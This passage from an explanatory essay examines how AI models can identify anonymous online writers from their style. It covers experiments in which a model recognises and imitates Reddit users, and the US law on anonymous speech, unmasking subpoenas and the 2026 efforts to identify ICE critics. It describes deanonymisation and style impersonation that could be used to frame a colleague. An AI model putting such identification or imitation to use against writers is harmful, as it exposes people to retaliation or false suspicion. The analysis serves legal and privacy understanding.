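Deleting old posts has the same weakness. It can hide them from an investigator who visits the site later, and perhaps keep them out of the training data for future models. But it doesn't change a model that has already learned from them, because training has already adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so it may still be able to recognise someone who deleted a ten-year-old account that July. Desai and colleagues point out that a writer can do nothing about this once the model has finished training.

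### Imitation

A model that recognises someone's writing can sometimes reproduce it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and a subreddit for each, but no writing samples, and asked for two comments in each user's style. They then showed the imitations to Opus 5.5 without the usernames and asked who had written them.

The result depended on whether Opus 5.5 rated the account as familiar and had correctly identified it from real comments. Where both were true, it attributed at least one of the two imitations to the imitated user for 74 of 166 accounts (45%). The figure was 4% for accounts it rated as familiar but had not identified, and zero for the 149 accounts it had neither rated as familiar nor identified.

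The same model wrote and judged the comments, so it may have recognised its own idea of a user, which other readers would not share. An imitation could also succeed through its subject matter if a user always returns to the same topic. The test doesn't show that a friend or a forensic linguist would be fooled.

Even so, imitation disguises a writer in a way that plain rewriting does not, by pointing an investigator towards someone else. If that person is real, they may come under suspicion. A malicious user could do this on purpose by having a model write a leak or a threat in a colleague's style. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) cites Srivastava and colleagues, who concluded that such impersonation weakens the assumption that a writer's style is a stable, hard-to-forge fingerprint. People with a large body of public writing would be the easiest to frame this way, and they are also the easiest to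 identify.

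## Anonymous speech under the First Amendment

Writers who can't hide their identity from a model may still have legal protection. American law on anonymous speech developed in response to laws that require people to sign what they publish and orders that force someone who knows a writer's name to reveal it. An investigator who works out the name from public text uses neither.

### The right to speak anonymously

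The US Supreme Court first struck down a ban on anonymous handbills in *Talley v. California* (1960). Los Angeles required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people responsible for it. The city fined Manuel Talley $10 for distributing leaflets that urged a boycott of merchants over racial discrimination in employment. Justice Hugo Black wrote that persecuted groups had often had to criticise their rulers anonymously or not at all, and that fear of reprisal would deter peaceful discussion. The city said it needed names to trace fraud and libel, but its rule was not limited to handbills of that kind. The Court left open whether a narrower rule would be valid.

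In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court gave broader reasons for protecting anonymous speech. Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that an author might fear retaliation, want privacy, or hope that readers would judge the argument without knowing who made it. A state that restricts anonymous political speech of this kind must show that its law is narrowly tailored to an overriding interest.

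A school official who had seen McIntyre distributing the leaflets later filed the complaint against her. The Court decided only that Ohio could not make her sign them and did not consider whether the official was free to identify her.

Arbatman and Villasenor (2022) explain in *Anonymous Expression and "Unmasking" in Civil and Criminal Proceedings* that the right to speak anonymously has limits. Anonymity gives no extra protection to defamation, copyright infringement or genuine threats, and commercial speech gets less protection than political speech.

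### When courts unmask a speaker

Someone who wants to sue an anonymous poster usually has to get the name from records. In the usual trail, as Arbatman and Villasenor describe it, the website has the internet address the user posted from, the internet provider can connect that address to a building, and the building's router may have logged which laptop was in use. An unmasking subpoena is a legal demand for records like these. Tor, a browser that relays traffic through several computers, can break the trail, but it doesn't change the words of the post.

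The best-known test for civil lawsuits comes from *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), in which a software company sued people who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court set out five steps:

1. The company must try to notify the posters, including on the same message board, and give them time to object.
2. It must identify the exact statements it is suing over.
3. It must show that those statements, if the facts are as it alleges, would give it a valid legal claim.
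4. It must produce evidence for each element of the claim.
5. The judge then weighs the poster's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the company's need for the name.

Dendrite did not get the name of "John Doe No. 3" because it had not shown that the posts harmed it.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), which a town councilman brought over comments on a local website, the Delaware Supreme Court kept the notice and evidence requirements but dropped the separate weighing at the end. The person suing must have enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge throws out claims that no reasonable jury could accept, but only on facts within that person's control. A politician who sues for defamation must eventually prove that the writer knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, but doesn't have to prove this before learning who the writer is,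 because it is hard to show about a stranger. The court refused to unmask the poster because readers would have taken the comments as opinion.

Protection still depends heavily on where the lawsuit is filed. Courts in some states follow *Dendrite* and others follow *Cahill*, and judges and scholars disagree about which protects speakers more. A Virginia statute offers much weaker protection. Under that statute, showing that the posts "may be tortious or illegal" can be enough to identify a speaker.

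Anonymous speakers have less protection in criminal investigations. In practice, prosecutors issue the subpoenas for a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide in secret whether to bring charges. In 2017 federal prosecutors used a grand jury subpoena to order Glassdoor, a site where workers review their employers, to identify more than 100 users who had reviewed a government contractor. They were investigating the contractor for fraud and wanted the reviewers as witnesses. After Glassdoor objected, the prosecutors cut the list to eight.

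Glassdoor asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to apply a demanding test from a 1972 case about a Black Panther newspaper. Under that test, the government must show that it has a compelling interest, that the information it seeks is substantially connected to that interest, and that it is intruding no more than necessary. The court instead relied on *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), in which the Supreme Court refused to let reporters withhold their sources from a grand jury. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the reviews were protected speech but held that Glassdoor had to comply unless the investigation was in bad faith. Courts presume good faith, so the person resisting must prove otherwise.

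Arbatman and Villasenor consider this too weak. They prefer the approach a Wisconsin federal court took in 2007, when it used a filtering procedure to narrow a subpoena for the identities of Amazon customers. The procedure still let prosecutors find witnesses without learning every customer's name.

### First Choice and the injury from a demand

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) strengthened the position of people who want to challenge a subpoena early. First Choice is a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of many of its donors. First Choice sued, but lower federal courts dismissed the case, reasoning that it had suffered no injury because no state court had yet enforced the subpoena.

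The justices unanimously disagreed. They held that a demand for donors' names discourages people from associating with a group as soon as officials make it, even if officials would need a court to enforce it. A promise to keep the names confidential does not remove this harm, because donors may fear the officials themselves. But the Court decided only that First Choice could sue, and did not rule on whether the subpoena was lawful.

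Lawyers expect the ruling to matter beyond donors. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) sees implications for organisations that hold data on members and supporters. *Supreme Court Unanimously Limits State AG's Subpoena Power Over Donor Information*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, suggests that organisations outside the nonprofit sector may be able to use the ruling. Techdirt's *With First Choice Women's Centers V. Davenport* (2026) predicts that the ruling will help people challenge other subpoenas that threaten anonymity.

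The justices based the ruling on the right to associate with others, so someone who posts alone would need a court to extend it. In the Glassdoor case, the Ninth Circuit called the users "necessarily strangers to each other" and gave little weight to their claim of association. A lone critic could argue that demanding a writer's name deters speech just as demanding a donor's name deters giving, and *McIntyre* supports that argument. The subpoena goes to the platform, so the critic would also have to find out about it.

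### The subpoenas over immigration enforcement

The question became urgent in 2026, when federal officials sought the names of many people who had criticised Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). They began mainly with administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge but needs a court to enforce. *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that DHS has issued more than 185,000 subpoenas without judicial oversight since January 2025. That total includes subpoenas that were not about critics, but the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) says that hundreds in the past year sought information about people who criticised ICE online.

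DHS has often withdrawn demands when someone objected. Some of its subpoenas are routine, but ICE has withdrawn others after users or companies challenged them, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. These withdrawals protect the user but also prevent a judge from ruling on whether the demand was lawful.

Trujillo (2026), in *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users*, reports that DHS dropped an administrative subpoena when a Reddit user challenged it, and that the government then obtained a grand jury subpoena for much of the same information. In what appears to be the same case, the user's lawyers at the Civil Liberties Defense Center say the new subpoena came the next day. They lost before Judge James Boasberg in Washington, and the case is on appeal under seal.

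Grand jury subpoenas are easy to issue and hard to fight. Bonnie Greenberg, a former federal prosecutor, says in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* that only one person tried to quash one in her 37 years in the job, and that person lost. But when Reddit resisted four grand jury subpoenas about ICE posts in the first half of 2026, prosecutors withdrew them or stopped pursuing the users' names, Whittaker reports.

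On November 16, 2026, four social media users filed a class action, *Bluesky Poster 1 v. Pirro*, to stop what prosecutors call Investigation 18. The ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) counts 35 known subpoenas, sent to companies including Bluesky, X and Meta, and suggests that the true number is much higher. The plaintiffs argue that the government is acting in bad faith, to gather intelligence on dissenters and retaliate against them. Under *Branzburg*, that argument is probably their best chance of winning.

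ICE denies trying to suppress speech. It told Robinson (2026), in *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*, that it investigates all credible threats to its employees, officers and their families. One plaintiff responded to an ICE-related shooting by writing "Burn ICE to the ground", according to the Associated Press report *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026). Prosecutors could say they need the writer's name to find out whether such a post is a threat. The plaintiffs could answer that the post is angry exaggeration about an agency and names no person to attack. Another plaintiff, a college student, posted an expletive aimed at DHS, ICE and President Trump, which is much harder to read as a threat.

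The government must respond by December 14, and Boasberg will hear arguments on January 6, 2027. The subpoenas seek account records. ICE says it uses "various forms of technology" in its investigations, but that isn't evidence that it has used stylometry on these critics.

### Identification without a subpoena

A subpoena for a user's identity can be challenged. Reddit, for example, can refuse to comply, warn the user or make prosecutors defend the demand before a judge. If a government agent instead gives a model some public posts and asks who wrote them, no company receives a demand and the writer gets no notice.

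ICE agents spent more than a month trying to identify a critic on Reddit before turning to a grand jury, according to The Intercept (2026). A model that recognised the critic's writing could have made the grand jury subpoena unnecessary. For now, this method would work best against people who have written a lot in public, and agents might still want account records to confirm the name.

*Talley* and *McIntyre* concerned laws requiring names on leaflets, and the unmasking cases concerned demands for records that identify a speaker. Applying these cases to AI that infers an author's identity from public text is reasoning by analogy, not settled law.

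### Whether inference injures the writer

The government's best precedent is *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). The US Army had collected information about civilians' political activities, much of it from news reports and public meetings. Activists sued, arguing that the programme discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue merely because the programme's existence made them afraid.

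A government lawyer could say the same about running a model on public posts, since the writer chose to publish them and the government has not ordered anyone to do anything. In *First Choice*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Laird* because New Jersey had targeted the group, commanded it to produce names and backed the command with possible sanctions. A government agent who uses a model may target a writer, but the agent issues no command and threatens no sanction.

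The writer's lawyer could answer that *Laird* involved no specific action against the people who sued, whereas singling out a critic and finding their name is a specific action. In compelled-disclosure cases, the Court has also recognised the harm of being known to hostile officials. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), it protected the NAACP's membership list because exposure would drive members away. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it held that a demand for donors' names could deter giving even if only officials saw them. A critic who fears a visit from federal agents has the same reason to stay silent whether the agents got the name from Reddit or from a model.

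*Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches, offers some support. The Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a phone's location history, partly because such records make it easy to track people in ways that once took great effort. The loss of practical obscurity raises a similar concern. But the police in *Carpenter* obtained private records from a phone company, whereas forum posts are public.

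Under current law, the government has the stronger argument if it only identifies the writer. Its argument is much weaker if it then uses the name to punish protected speech, because a retaliation claim does not depend on how officials learned who the writer was. Proof is difficult in practice, because someone who never learns that an agency used a model is unlikely to be able to challenge that use.

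### Employers, companies and other private investigators

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private people. A private hospital's managers don't violate it if they use a model to identify the nurse who complained about the rota, and neither does a stalker or a journalist who does the same.

*Dendrite* applied to a private company only because the company needed a court's help. Today such a company could compare the posts with any writing it could find by likely authors. If it identified the author, it could sue that person by name without going through the five steps. If the author was an employee, it could also fire them without suing, even if the posts were true and lawful.

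There are two arguments for extending the constitutional protection to identification by private parties. If officials ask a contractor to identify their critics, a court could treat the contractor as the government's agent. Arbatman and Villasenor also raise the unresolved question of whether a legislature violates the Constitution when it authorises a private party to do something the government could not do itself. Neither argument applies when an employer identifies an employee without government involvement. The employee would have to rely on other law, such as the federal statute that protects many private-sector workers who complain together about their working conditions. Laws against stalking and harassment may help other writers, but they mostly punish what someone does with a writer's name and do not restore the writer's anonymity.

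### A stylometric match as grounds or evidence

A wrong match could still be enough for a grand jury subpoena, because prosecutors do not need probable cause, the level of suspicion required for a search warrant. In a civil case, even a perfect match would not satisfy the *Dendrite* test, because the court considers whether the statement was unlawful, and a match shows only who may have written it.

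The best argument for using an authorship match is that investigators can check it. In 1996 the FBI compared the Unabomber's manifesto with letters and essays by Ted Kaczynski, which his family had supplied, and cited the similarities in its application to search his cabin. The comparison covered wording and ideas, and agents also had evidence about his life. They found bomb-making materials in the cabin, and a judge later refused to exclude the evidence from the search.

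But a check can harm an innocent person. If a model names the wrong nurse, an investigator may obtain that nurse's login records before discovering the mistake. We can't tell from experimental error rates how often this would happen in real investigations, where the true author may not be among the candidates, or someone may have deliberately imitated the nurse's style.

Courts are stricter about evidence at trial. Federal judges ask whether anyone has tested an expert's method, how often it errs, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal judge in New Jersey let an FBI expert describe similarities between anonymous and known writings but not say who wrote the anonymous ones.

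A commercial chatbot's answer would have difficulty passing these tests. The defence could not inspect the training data, the company might have changed the model since, and the model's explanation might not describe how it reached its answer. A fixed, published method that compares a few suspects would be more likely to pass, especially if an expert had measured its errors on similar texts. For now, a match from a general-purpose model is better treated as a lead than as proof.

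### Whether a law could ban the tools

A legislature might respond by banning software that identifies anonymous authors. The main obstacle to such a ban is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale and use of records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed, mainly to stop drug companies from using them for marketing. The Supreme Court treated the creation and sharing of information as speech, and struck down the law because it singled out particular speakers and a particular kind of message.

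Opponents of a ban could argue that an author's name is also information, and that a model derives it from text anyone may read. A ban would hinder historians, as well as journalists who expose a politician's secret account. A law against publishing the name could conflict with another line of cases, which protects publishing truthful information obtained lawfully.

Supporters could point out that Vermont let others use the same records for other purposes. The Court suggested that a broader privacy law, with only a few justified exceptions, would present a different case. A law that applied to everyone who identifies private individuals without consent would be closer to that model. Supporters could also say that such a law regulates conduct, much as laws against stalking do. A broader ban would discriminate less between speakers, but it would also block more legitimate research and reporting.

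Limiting the government's own use of these models would avoid most of this problem. Congress could require federal agents to get a judge's approval before they use a model to name an anonymous critic, and to notify the person afterwards. *Sorrell* would be little obstacle, because the law would restrict only government investigators. The law would restore some of the notice and review that a subpoena can provide, but it would not stop a private employer from running the same search.
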